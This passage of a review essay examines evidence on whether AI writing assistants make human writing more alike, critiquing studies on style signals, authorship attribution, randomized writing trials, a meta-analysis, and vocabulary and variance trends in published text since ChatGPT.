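In their third study, Sourati and colleagues measured how strongly certain kinds of words correlate with certain traits, before and after rewriting. This avoids the problem of the fixed classifier, because if an assistant adds the same number of pronouns per thousand words to every text, the correlation between pronouns and extraversion doesn't change. A weaker correlation after rewriting therefore indicates a loss that a uniform shift can't explain.

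Some of the links weakened after rewriting. Women in Congress used more negative emotion words than men, but the difference fell from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The link between age and words about the future weakened from −0.09 to −0.04. The strongest of the links reported in detail survived. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 afterwards. The correlation between valuing purity and using religious words went from 0.206 to 0.211.

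Sourati and colleagues count a link as lost when it stops being statistically significant, which exaggerates the change in some cases. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns lost its significance when it fell from 0.064 to 0.055, a negligible difference. They also count the link between loyalty and words about friends as lost, after its correlation fell from 0.075 to 0.060. With more than 3,600 texts, a correlation of 0.060 is still very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives the same p-value and confidence interval for this correlation as for the extraversion one, so one set is probably a copying error. The study is fair evidence that rewriting weakens some faint signals, but it does not show that rewriting generally erases the links between language and personality.

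### Native-language signals

A writer's first language (L1) also leaves traces in their English. Japanese has no articles, for example, and Japanese researchers tend to use "the" less often. Utami and Sasano (*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, 2026) studied whether these traces are fading from abstracts in computational linguistics. They trained two language models to sort abstracts into eight language groups, including American and British English, and tested them on 400 abstracts from each of three periods. They inferred the authors' first languages from names and institutions, so some labels may be wrong.

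| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

For both classifiers, the fall in accuracy was statistically significant between the first two periods but not between the last two. Utami and Sasano conclude that homogenization began before large language models, around 2016, when neural machine translation became widely available. Gemma's last accuracy figure may be too low, because its results for the eight groups average 61.5%, and with equally sized groups this average should equal its accuracy.

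The non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT. With 400 abstracts per period, Qwen's final fall of 1.7 points has a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way, so the data are compatible with both a small rise and a fall as large as the earlier one.

The classifiers were also the same in all three periods, so they could have failed because academic writing changed for everyone. Utami and Sasano reply that accuracy had already fallen in 2016–2022, which overlaps with the training data from 1999–2021. This only partly answers the objection, since the earlier training texts could still be a poor guide to later writing. The field's subjects also changed greatly when neural networks became dominant.

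The errors also point to a shift. Qwen's results imply that it labelled about 106 of the 400 most recent abstracts as Korean, though only 50 were. In the oldest period, it used that label about 47 times. It seems unlikely that so many researchers had started to write like Koreans. Older Korean papers were scarce, so the classifier may have learned to associate features of recent papers with Korean authors. Training a separate classifier for each period would test this.

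Utami and Sasano compared grammatical features without using a classifier. They found that the gaps between the language groups in the use of articles and subordinate clauses narrowed in 2023–2025. This is more direct evidence of convergence than classifier results, though they do not report a significance test for the narrowing.

Utami and Sasano also had three models (Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o) rewrite the abstracts, and never used a model to classify its own rewrites. The requests ranged from proofreading to rewriting for a high-quality publication. Rewriting lowered F1 by 0.15 to 0.35, compared with a drop of about 0.11 between the oldest and newest abstracts. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, Qwen used the American English label about 114 times, up from 58, and correctly labeled only 11% of the British ones, down from 56%. Utami and Sasano regard these results as an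 upper bound on the current effect, because not all researchers use assistants, and those who do may not apply them to every sentence.

Those results are averages over the three requests, so they don't show how much harm proofreading does. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) separates the levels of editing, using 450 essays by learners of English from nine language groups. According to Wang, it found that a classifier recognized the writer's first language in 88.9% of the originals and in 85.1% after people had corrected only the errors. When a language model corrected the grammar without that limit, the figure was 64.9%, and after paraphrasing it was 28.7%. Most of the signal therefore wasn't in the errors. A learner who wants correct English that still sounds like her own should ask for the smallest possible corrections and check that the assistant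 made no other changes.

### Whether people can edit their own style back in

Many people instead have an assistant write the first draft and then edit it themselves. Baumler and colleagues asked 81 people to do this for tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Each person listed what the text should include, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words. Each participant edited four such drafts to sound like themselves and wrote two other texts without AI.

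The participants recovered some of their own style by editing. On tasks where they rated style as most important, their edits raised the average LUAR similarity between the drafts and their unassisted writing from 0.51 to 0.56, and lowered the similarity to the model's writing from 0.73 to 0.69. Editing moved the texts closer to each person's own style than to other people's, so the participants did more than make the drafts sound human. Even so, the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to their editors' own, and they were more like other participants' edited texts than like their editors' unassisted writing.

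Even two unassisted texts by the same person would not have a similarity of 1, so these averages don't show that people recovered only a small fraction of their style. The similarity between each person's two unassisted texts would be a realistic ceiling. LUAR also had little evidence of each person's style. When Baumler and colleagues gave it one unassisted text and 81 candidates, it ranked the same person's other text first only 45% of the time. The tasks also differed, and someone may write vows and apologies quite differently.

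Across all participants, the edited texts were more alike than the unassisted ones but more varied than the model's drafts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI detection in Russian, notes that editing can bring a text closer to its author's style even when the text still measures as machine-like. Whether the editing succeeded therefore depends on whether a researcher measures similarity to the author or to machine writing.

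Some small edits were effective, such as changing "cozy" to "comfortable", restoring British spellings or removing dashes. Unusual punctuation and apparent typing errors also made texts more like their editors' other writing, which fits the finding that grammar correction removes part of what distinguishes a writer's style.

The participants rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than what they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to work this way in future. Their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). The participants may have overlooked traces of the model's style, or LUAR may respond to features that people don't consider part of their voice.

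### Privacy and recognition by readers

Novelists may want AI editing to preserve their stylistic habits, but removing such habits can protect other writers, such as whistleblowers, by making their work harder to attribute. Zhai and colleagues point out that attribution threatens activists and journalists who publish anonymously for their safety. Sourati and colleagues note that weaker signals of personal traits could reduce surveillance and discrimination.

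An AI rewrite doesn't reliably hide a writer's identity, however. If an investigator can guess which assistant a suspect used, he can run the suspect's known writing through it and retrain his attribution model on the result. He may not need to know the exact tool, since Zhai and colleagues' model was still 66.4% accurate when they trained it on a mixture of texts from both programs. An investigator can also identify a writer by the subject of a text when the style isn't enough, as the Reuters articles show.

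Protection also varies from person to person. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 could paraphrase texts to hide who wrote them. This worked well for some authors and failed for others, so one person can't rely on an average result. Targeting a writer's particular habits may help. Wang describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues with ten bloggers, in which ordinary paraphrasing lowered an attribution model's F1 from 66 to 37 on a scale of 100. When the language model first described each writer's habits and then suppressed them, F1 fell to 26.

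The same loss creates problems for anyone who uses style as evidence. A teacher who compares a student's essay with earlier work might conclude that somebody else wrote it, even though the student wrote the draft and only asked an assistant to polish it. Malik and Awan warn that heavily rewritten texts may also escape AI detectors. The teacher would then have no sign that an assistant caused the mismatch.

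None of these experiments tested whether readers who know a writer would still recognize her. LUAR chooses from a fixed list of candidates using only the text. A friend also has shared memories, and might recognize an email from a nickname or a familiar complaint even if every sentence has changed. The friend might also notice that the email doesn't sound like the writer, even if an attribution model still identifies her correctly. Malik and Awan call for studies of human recognition. One such study could show people original and edited messages by several friends, without names, and ask who wrote each one. Some messages would need to contain few personal details, because otherwise correct answers wouldn't show whether readers had recognized the style or the details.

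## Running experiments with people who write with AI

In the rewriting experiments described so far, software gave whole texts to a model and researchers measured the output. People who write with an assistant use only some of what it suggests. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 65 people write short essays while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. The writers saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 12% of them. They dismissed most of the others within half a second, probably often without reading them. In about 60% of the essays, they later changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion.

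Having a model rewrite a whole text therefore overstates its effect on somebody who accepts only an occasional phrase. But a model can contribute much of the text even when writers accept a small share of its suggestions. GPT-4o supplied an average of 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Each suggestion could be up to ten words long, and an essay needed only 50 words.

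Experiments that use software to rewrite finished texts can also miss effects. If an assistant proposes the same plot to two writers, their stories can converge even if it never changes a sentence. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that 56% of students with access to ChatGPT asked it to explain concepts, while 29% asked it for drafts and 23% for edits. Explanations can influence what students write, but an experiment that starts from finished texts can't detect this.

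### What a sound trial needs

A trial should randomly assign people to write with or without the assistant, because people who choose to use one may already write differently from those who don't. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) offered 379 people $3 to write an essay or story alone, or another sum to write it with ChatGPT. Depending on the offer, ChatGPT either polished their own text or wrote the first draft. Texts by different people were less diverse when ChatGPT had written the draft.

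We would expect that result if drafts homogenize writing, but the participants chose how to work, and those with less confidence in their writing valued the help more. If less confident people also write more conventional essays, ChatGPT did not cause all of the difference. The payment for working with ChatGPT varied at random between $1.50 and $4.50, so a researcher could compare people by the payment they were offered instead of the choice they made. This comparison would still be imperfect, because higher pay might also make people write more carefully.

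After random assignment, the analysis should keep everyone in their original group, including people who ignore the assistant. Including them dilutes the measured effect, and more so for spread than for most outcomes, because spread depends on pairs of writers. If half the people offered the assistant use it, only a quarter of the pairs in that group consist of two users. If those pairs become more similar by 0.04 and all other pairs stay the same, the group's average similarity rises by only 0.01. Economists often estimate the effect of actual use by dividing the difference between groups by the share of people who took up the offer. Here that gives 0.02, half the true effect.

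The software should log every suggestion and keystroke, because a rise in similarity could come from text that people accepted from the model or from changes in the sentences they typed themselves. Only the changes in their own sentences are likely to continue without the assistant.

The trial also needs several topics, because a model may give nearly everyone the same answer to one question and varied answers to another. For each topic, the researcher calculates the average distance between pairs of writers within each group and compares the two averages. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher shuffles the group labels among the writers, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times.

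Like the bootstrap, this permutation test accounts for the overlap between pairs. When Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians with Americans who wrote without AI, they instead treated 2,728 pairs of essays by only 53 people as independent. Their test gave a p-value below 0.001 for a difference they call negligible in size.

### When the model writes part of the text

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) ran an early experiment that met most of these requirements. They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order and on different topics. GPT-3 was a base model, while OpenAI had trained InstructGPT further on human feedback. When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue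 the text.

Writers accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time, probably because suggestions appeared only when they asked for them. Each model contributed about a third of the characters in the essays written with it. To compare the content, Padmakumar and He had another model summarize every essay as a list of key points, then scored how much wording the lists shared, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than either of the other sets, while the GPT-3 essays did not differ significantly from those that people wrote alone.

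According to the logs, the similarity came from InstructGPT's text. Key points contributed by InstructGPT resembled one another more than those contributed by GPT-3, while the writers' own key points were about equally similar in both groups. Repeated five-word phrases also came mainly from InstructGPT, and many, such as "sports like extreme mountain climbing", echoed the essay question. InstructGPT offered five continuations at a time, and these were nearly twice as similar to one another as GPT-3's.

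Padmakumar and He conclude that the assistant didn't affect the writers' own words or arguments. Their evidence is good for stock phrases, which people repeated about equally often in the text they typed themselves in all three conditions. Their evidence is weaker for arguments because they compared the writers' own key points only between the two AI conditions, so both models could have changed what people chose to argue. A count of repeated phrases also reveals little about function words or sentence structure.

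The statistical tests treat every essay's similarity score as independent, but each score depends on the other essays on the same topic, and each writer contributed several essays. The gap between the two models is therefore less certain than the reported significance suggests.

Agarwal and colleagues asked whether AI suggestions make people from one country write like people from another. They randomly assigned 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The most common food suggestions were pizza and sushi, and the most common holiday suggestion was Christmas.

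Using embeddings, they found that the suggestions made essays more alike within each country. They also concluded that Indians who received suggestions wrote more like Americans, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. When they analyzed the essays by hand, they found that these participants described their own food and festivals with less cultural nuance and from a more Western point of view.

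Showing that GPT-4o moved Indians' writing toward American writing requires comparing their essays with those of Americans who wrote without it, a group the experiment included. Comparing Indians and Americans who both used GPT-4o would not be enough, because the two groups could have become more similar by both moving toward the model's default style.

However, an embedding of a whole essay depends heavily on its subject. If an Indian writer accepts "pizza" instead of naming a dish from home, the essay becomes more similar to the American essays even though the writer's grammar hasn't changed. The email is a better test of style because everyone made the same request and the suggestions were generic phrases such as "finds you well". The Indian participants also took more of their text from the model, so any larger change in their writing may be partly due to heavier use, and not only to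 a greater cultural distance from GPT-4o.

### When the model supplies only ideas or comments

An assistant can make texts more alike even when people write every sentence themselves. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group wrote without help, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. In the two groups with access, 88% asked for at least one idea.

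Readers rated stories as more novel when the writers had access to AI ideas, and 8% more novel when the writers could request up to five. But the stories also became more similar to others in the same group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. Doshi and Hauser report that these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among people who wrote without help.

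A range is a poor unit of comparison because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the range for 95 stories should be about five standard deviations. The increases are then about 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations, which are easier to compare with other experiments.

The stories were also about 5% more similar to the ideas their writers had received than unassisted stories were to randomly chosen GPT-4 ideas on the same topic. This is the content equivalent of pull, and it suggests that writers stayed close to the plot they were given.

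*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius et al., 2026) tested lighter help from newer models. Participants spent about five minutes on each of two essays, one argumentative and one creative. Some wrote alone, while others received comments of up to 50 words from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, or both models in different roles. On the argumentative essay, for example, one model raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence.

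The average similarity of the essays' key points was 0.735 for people who wrote alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant, a significant difference (p = 0.033). With two assistants it was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the specialized pair preserved more diversity than the single assistant. But the direct comparison between one assistant and two gave a p-value of 0.065, so the pair's advantage could be due to chance.

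Even if the advantage is real, the trial can't show whether it came from the second model or from the division of roles. A second model may not add much variety by itself. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave answers more alike than those of 102 people. However, the single-assistant group combined users of GPT-5.2 with users of Claude, and people who all use the same model might converge more than this group did.

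The exclusions are a more serious concern. Kumar and colleagues analysed only 247 of the 419 people they recruited, after removing those who failed an attention check or wrote fewer than 40 words in either essay. Judging by the test statistics for essay quality, about 120 of the remaining participants had written alone, compared with about 65 who had one assistant and 60 who had two. If the groups started out equal in size, the exclusions removed far more people from the two AI groups. The remaining groups might then differ in ways that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

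### A trial that found no convergence

Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to computer rooms with or without access to AI. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn and write an essay of about 500 words about one topic: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. All students received an introductory text on their topic. Those in the AI group also had a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o, which about two-thirds of them used.

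A detector classified 6.6% of the text in the control group as AI-generated, and 22.2 percentage points more in the AI group. But the average similarity between essays on the same question hardly differed. It was 0.788 in the control group and 0.003 higher in the AI group, with a standard error of 0.007. Contractor and Reyes estimate a rise of 0.004 for the students who used ChatGPT. They scaled the group difference by the share of users, which understates the effect if it occurs only when both students in a pair used ChatGPT. Two-thirds of the students used it, so both did in about 43% of pairs, and the effect on those pairs would be about 0.007, which is still small.

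They also found no significant change in the average length, readability or lexical diversity of the essays. These averages can't show whether the students' styles converged. Testing that would require comparing how much the scores vary within each group.

### The average across studies

The broadest summary of these effects is a meta-analysis by De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, which pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They found a small but statistically significant homogenization effect that publication bias did not explain. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper reporting the same analysis, gives the effect size as d = 0.334.

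This means the average similarity score was a third of a standard deviation higher with AI than without. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work has about a 59% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unassisted one. The two sets overlap heavily, so the effect would be hard to notice in a small class.

The figure also depends on how each study calculates its standard deviation. Suppose similarity has a standard deviation of 0.10 across individual pairs of texts, but only 0.05 across writers' average scores. An increase of 0.02 then gives a d of 0.2 with the first standard deviation and 0.4 with the second. If the studies made this choice differently, their average is only a rough guide.

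De Rooij and Biskjaer define homogenization as reduced diversity of meanings, and their studies include idea generation and visual art as well as writing, so the average isn't an estimate for writing style either.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree less than they appear to. The 95% confidence interval for the student essays runs from about −0.011 to 0.017. The standard error implies that the similarity scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the upper limit is about a third of a standard deviation. The trial therefore makes a large effect unlikely but can't quite exclude one as large as the average in the meta-analysis. The real margin of error is probably somewhat wider, because these scores aren't independent either.

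The table shows how similarity changed in the experiments that report comparable figures. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant. The studies use different measures, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | What the model supplied | What the researchers compared | Change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He, GPT-3 | About a third of the text | Wording of key points | +0.004* |
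| Padmakumar and He, InstructGPT | About a third of the text | Wording of key points | +0.012 |
| Doshi and Hauser, one idea | A story idea | Meaning of stories | +0.009 |
| Kumar and colleagues, one assistant | Comments | Meaning of key points | +0.013 |
| Kumar and colleagues, two assistants | Comments | Meaning of key points | +0.002* |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations and some text | Meaning of essays | +0.003* |

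How alike the texts become seems to depend more on whether the model offers different people the same things than on how much of the text it writes. GPT-3 and InstructGPT contributed about the same amount, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. GPT-4's story ideas had an effect even though people wrote the stories themselves. With the same model and kind of help, a larger share of model text should still increase convergence, because any two texts are then more likely to contain the same suggestion.

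Contractor and Reyes suggest that their essay questions were open enough to allow many good answers. The meta-analysis gives this some support, because it found a stronger effect when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem than when the task had few constraints. But the essay questions were not very open. One named the three barriers to carbon capture that students had to analyse. The questions in the InstructGPT experiment, such as what students should learn at school, left more room for different answers, and those essays did converge.

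The shared reading is a more convincing explanation. Even without AI, the students' essays were slightly more similar to the introductory text (0.814) than to one another (0.788). When everyone draws on the same source, the essays are already so similar that an assistant offering the same facts can't make them much more alike. A researcher could test this by giving the introductory text to only half of the students in each group. If the explanation is right, AI should make the essays more alike among students who have to find their own sources.

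These trials mostly measured content, which is another reason for caution. Reducing essays to key points removes nearly all of the writer's style, and the embeddings mainly captured meaning. Other trials, including one with 100 writers, have measured stance separately. The repeated phrases in the InstructGPT experiment are closer to style, but many came from the essay questions.

The clearest evidence on style still comes from Baumler and colleagues, who used a style embedding and found that texts people edited from AI drafts were more alike than those they wrote alone. But every edited text started as a complete draft by one model, so the result may not apply to people who accept an occasional suggestion. An easy way to test whether styles converge in more ordinary use would be to calculate the average Burrows's Delta between the student essays on each question, separately for the two groups.

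### Whether the effect lasts when people write alone

The most direct test of whether using AI affects later writing also comes from Contractor and Reyes. About a week after the first session, 205 of the students returned, and nearly all of them wrote another essay on the same topic, answering a different question without AI or any other source. Students who had earlier had access to AI wrote essays that were, on average, as similar to one another as those in the control group. The difference was 0.000, with a standard error of 0.016, which makes a lasting effect of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely.

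The detector found almost no AI-generated text in either group, and average length, readability and lexical diversity again didn't differ significantly. But graders rated the former AI users' writing style and clarity 0.27 standard deviations higher. The students may have learned something useful from the assistant without starting to write alike, though style and clarity was one of several ratings, and the difference could be due to chance.

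The test provides little evidence about the effects of prolonged use. The students had access to AI for at most 35 minutes, and only 9% of those who used it relied on it purely to do the work for them. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI before the trial, so the control group was not free of AI's influence. If months of earlier use had made all the students write more alike, the trial would not have detected it.

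De Rooij and Biskjaer report that homogenization may persist after people stop using AI. According to Dolan, this finding rests on a small group of studies in which participants did new creative tasks after working with a model, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The evidence is also about people's ideas, so it doesn't show that they keep a model's style.

A better test would follow people for several months. Everyone would first write several texts without AI on assigned topics. A random half would then use an assistant for their everyday writing while the others avoided it. At the end, everyone would write without AI on new topics, and the researcher could measure whether the assistant's users had moved toward its default style and whether the differences between them had shrunk. Because so many people already use AI, the researcher would probably have to pay some regular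 users to stop. The trial would then also show whether their writing becomes more varied again.

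## Tracking style in published text before and after ChatGPT

Published text covers years of ordinary AI use, which no trial has yet done. But researchers did not randomly assign its writers to use assistants, and for most texts they don't know whether the writer used one. Studies of published text also tend to conflate how much of it shows signs of AI writing with whether writers' styles have become more alike.

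A rise in words that assistants favor, such as "delve", is evidence that people use assistants or have picked up their vocabulary, but it doesn't show how the spread between writers has changed. Suppose none of ten writers uses "delve". If an assistant adds it to the texts of five of them, the word becomes more common, but the writers now differ more in their use of it. They are alike on it again only when the assistant has added it to all ten writers' texts.

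### The excess-word method

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared with how often they would have expected them to appear based on earlier years. Researchers had used the same method to estimate the death toll of COVID-19 from excess deaths. The study used 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in the biomedical research database PubMed.

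For each word, they calculated p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it. They projected the share for 2024 from the shares in 2021 and 2022, leaving out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 · max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

If a word was becoming more common, the projection continues the rise for two more years. If it was becoming rarer, the projection stays at the 2022 level, which makes the estimate of the excess, p − q, more cautious.

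Suppose a word appeared in 20% of abstracts in 2021 and 20.5% in 2022. The projection for 2024 is 20.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 21.5%. If the actual share is 26.7%, the excess is 5.2 percentage points, which is what Kobak and colleagues found for "potential". If the extra uses all came from assistants, assistants must have worked on at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share would be higher, because an assistant doesn't put "potential" into every abstract it edits. If half of the edited abstracts contained the word, the share of abstracts edited would be 5.2 / (50 − 21.5), or about 18%.

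Counting several words together raises the lower bound. Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of ten common words, including "crucial", "notably" and "insights", gave an excess of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate list of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. The researchers averaged the two and concluded that assistants had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. By comparison, four words about COVID-19 had an excess of 6.9 points in 2021.

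Almost all the excess words of the pandemic years were about content, such as "respiratory", while almost all those of 2024 were style words, a shift that a new research topic would not explain. Two-thirds of these style words were verbs.

The bound still depends on two assumptions. The first is that word frequencies would have followed the projection without assistants. Kobak and colleagues chose words because their frequency had risen, and some would have risen anyway. Repeating the whole selection for a year such as 2019 would show how large an excess can arise without assistants. The second assumption is that the extra words came directly from assistants. The method can't distinguish a researcher who pasted in ChatGPT's "crucial" from one who picked up the word by reading other people's abstracts, though Kobak and colleagues expect this indirect effect to be much smaller and slower.

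Comparisons between groups need similar care. The estimated minimum was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Researchers in the second group may use assistants more, but native English speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting words that sound unnatural.

### Newer figures for news and the web

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences in each language, then compared its endings with the real ones to find words the model overuses. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the real ones. He then tracked each language's 20 most overused content words in a large collection of online news.

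Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the words the model overused became 15.1% more frequent on average. Comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5% less frequent. The overused words rose in 26 languages, including German (70.8%) and English (25.5%), and fell in eight, including Japanese (29.9%). All 34 changes are statistically significant, but the collection is so large that almost any change would be. A more informative result is that the overused words became more frequent relative to the comparison words in 28 of the 34 languages.

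The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of where each came from, and its mix of news sites changes from year to year. Juzek therefore couldn't tell whether a large change in one language occurred because journalists wrote differently or because a different kind of site was added. He also found that the model overuses words with similar meanings across languages, such as verbs for "emphasize" in 24 of them. He points out that this does not mean the languages are becoming more similar overall.

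In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used an open version of EditLens, the detector of AI editing described earlier, to analyse 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center, a US research organization. A public web archive had collected the pages between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%.

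The 35% is less certain than the 10%. According to Pew Research Center, only 10 to 15% of the pages in each sample carry a date, so the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which may not be typical of the web. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, probably mostly false alarms. It agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but both classify most pages as human, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. The agreement was 0.61 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect.

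*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found 35%, using a detector from the same company. That figure covers websites that were new in mid-2025, whereas Pew's covers all pages dated since November 2022. If both are right, the share among pages published in 2026 is probably well above 35%, because Pew's sample includes pages from 2023, when AI text was rarer.

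Bestvater and colleagues also counted dashes and AI-typical words on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the kind of dashes common in model output rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. The listed words, such as "crucial" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, but most of that increase had happened by the second half of 2023, when the rate was 21.4. Few pages in the earliest samples can have been dated after November 2022, so the low starting figure may be partly due to chance.

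### Variance before and after November 2022

Sourati and colleagues ran the largest test of whether published writing has become more alike. Before their rewriting experiment, they analysed about 778,000 texts: 318,490 stories from a creative-writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 arXiv abstracts in computational linguistics and computer vision. For each month from January 2018, they measured how much the texts varied on the five complexity features discussed earlier. The Reddit and arXiv data run to November 2024, and the Patch data end a year earlier.

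They first fitted an interrupted trend:

variance = a + b · time + c · after + d · time since launch

"After" is 0 before ChatGPT's launch and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend before the launch, c is a sudden jump at the launch, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. Suppose the variance was falling by 1 unit a month before the launch, c is −5 and d is −0.5. Ten months after the launch, the variance is 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 units lower than if the old trend had continued. The model also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring months, which would otherwise make the estimates look too certain.

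The table gives the results, with asterisks marking those that were not statistically significant. Sourati and colleagues say they measured time in months, but their coefficients and standard errors are consistent with each other only if the unit is a day. The outcome also appears to be in standard deviations of each monthly series. The table converts the trends to changes per year assuming both of these units.

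| | arXiv | Reddit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend before ChatGPT | −0.29 | −0.07* | +0.11 |
| Jump at launch | −0.04* | +0.42* | −1.41 |
| Change in trend afterwards | −0.51 | −0.77 | −0.80 |

In all three collections, the trend turned downward or became steeper, as we would expect if assistants were making texts more alike. The changes on Reddit and arXiv are unlikely to be due to chance. The result for Patch is weaker, because its p-value is 0.049 and it rests on only a year of data after ChatGPT's launch.

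However, the variance of the arXiv abstracts had been falling for nearly five years before ChatGPT. The model extends this decline in a straight line, so if the decline was already speeding up, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would include that acceleration. Fitting the same model with false launch dates, such as November 2020, would show how often a similar change in trend appears without a launch.

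Only Patch shows a sudden drop, of 1.41 standard deviations at ChatGPT's launch. This is hard to explain by AI use, because people took up ChatGPT over months and years, so its effect should have grown from almost nothing. A change in the site's contributors, formats or editing seems more likely. The gradual declines on Reddit and arXiv fit gradual adoption better, but other slow changes could also have produced them.

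The coefficients measure the declines in variance relative to ordinary month-to-month movement, not how much more alike the texts became. If the variance normally fluctuates by 1% from month to month, a decline of one standard deviation is only a 1% decline. Monthly variances expressed as percentages of their 2018 level would be easier to interpret.

### What the Granger test adds

The interrupted trend uses only the date of ChatGPT's launch. Sourati and colleagues also estimated each month's share of AI-written texts with a detector called Binoculars, then used a Granger test to check whether this share helps predict the variance. The test compares a forecast based only on the variance in previous months with one that also uses the AI share in those months. If the second forecast is better by more than chance would explain, the AI share is said to "Granger-cause" the variance, though this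 doesn't establish that it causes the variance to change.

The AI share helped predict the variance on arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002), but not on Patch (p = 0.114). The forecasts used the previous five months for arXiv and 20 for Reddit and Patch, based on a standard selection criterion. With 20 months of history for each series, the Reddit forecast estimates 41 coefficients from only 62 usable months. A forecast with so many coefficients can fit chance patterns in the data, and the usual p-values become unreliable.

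Most of that history also comes from before ChatGPT, when the measured AI share was mostly detector errors. At a lag of 20 months, a change in AI use in December 2022 could first affect a forecast in August 2024, and the data end that November. The longest lags therefore have about four months of data in which AI use could have mattered.

Sourati and colleagues suggest that the longer lag on Reddit reflects slower adoption there. But slower adoption would delay the rise in the AI share without lengthening the time between that rise and the fall in variance. A story that ChatGPT polished affects the variance in the month its author posts it. A 20-month lag would make sense only for an indirect effect, such as people gradually imitating AI-written stories.

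Binoculars creates another problem because it identifies AI text by how predictable the words are, and predictability is closely related to several of the complexity features, such as entropy. If Reddit stories became more formulaic for any reason, the detector could flag more of them while their complexity varied less. Sourati and colleagues reply that they used the variance of complexity, not its level. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a change in the kind of story people write can affect both. A record of AI use that doesn't depend on the text, such as writers' disclosures, would avoid this problem.

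Dolezal and colleagues tested the web more directly. They used an embedding of writing style to calculate the average similarity between pages in each of 33 monthly samples, then compared it with the share of AI text. The correlation was 0.24, which was not significant (p = 0.17). With 33 months, that result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.5, so it doesn't rule out convergence. They also used only the longest paragraph of each page, which gives an embedding little evidence of style. Similarity of meaning did rise with the AI share in the same samples (correlation 0.47).

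### Richer vocabulary is not evidence of variety between writers

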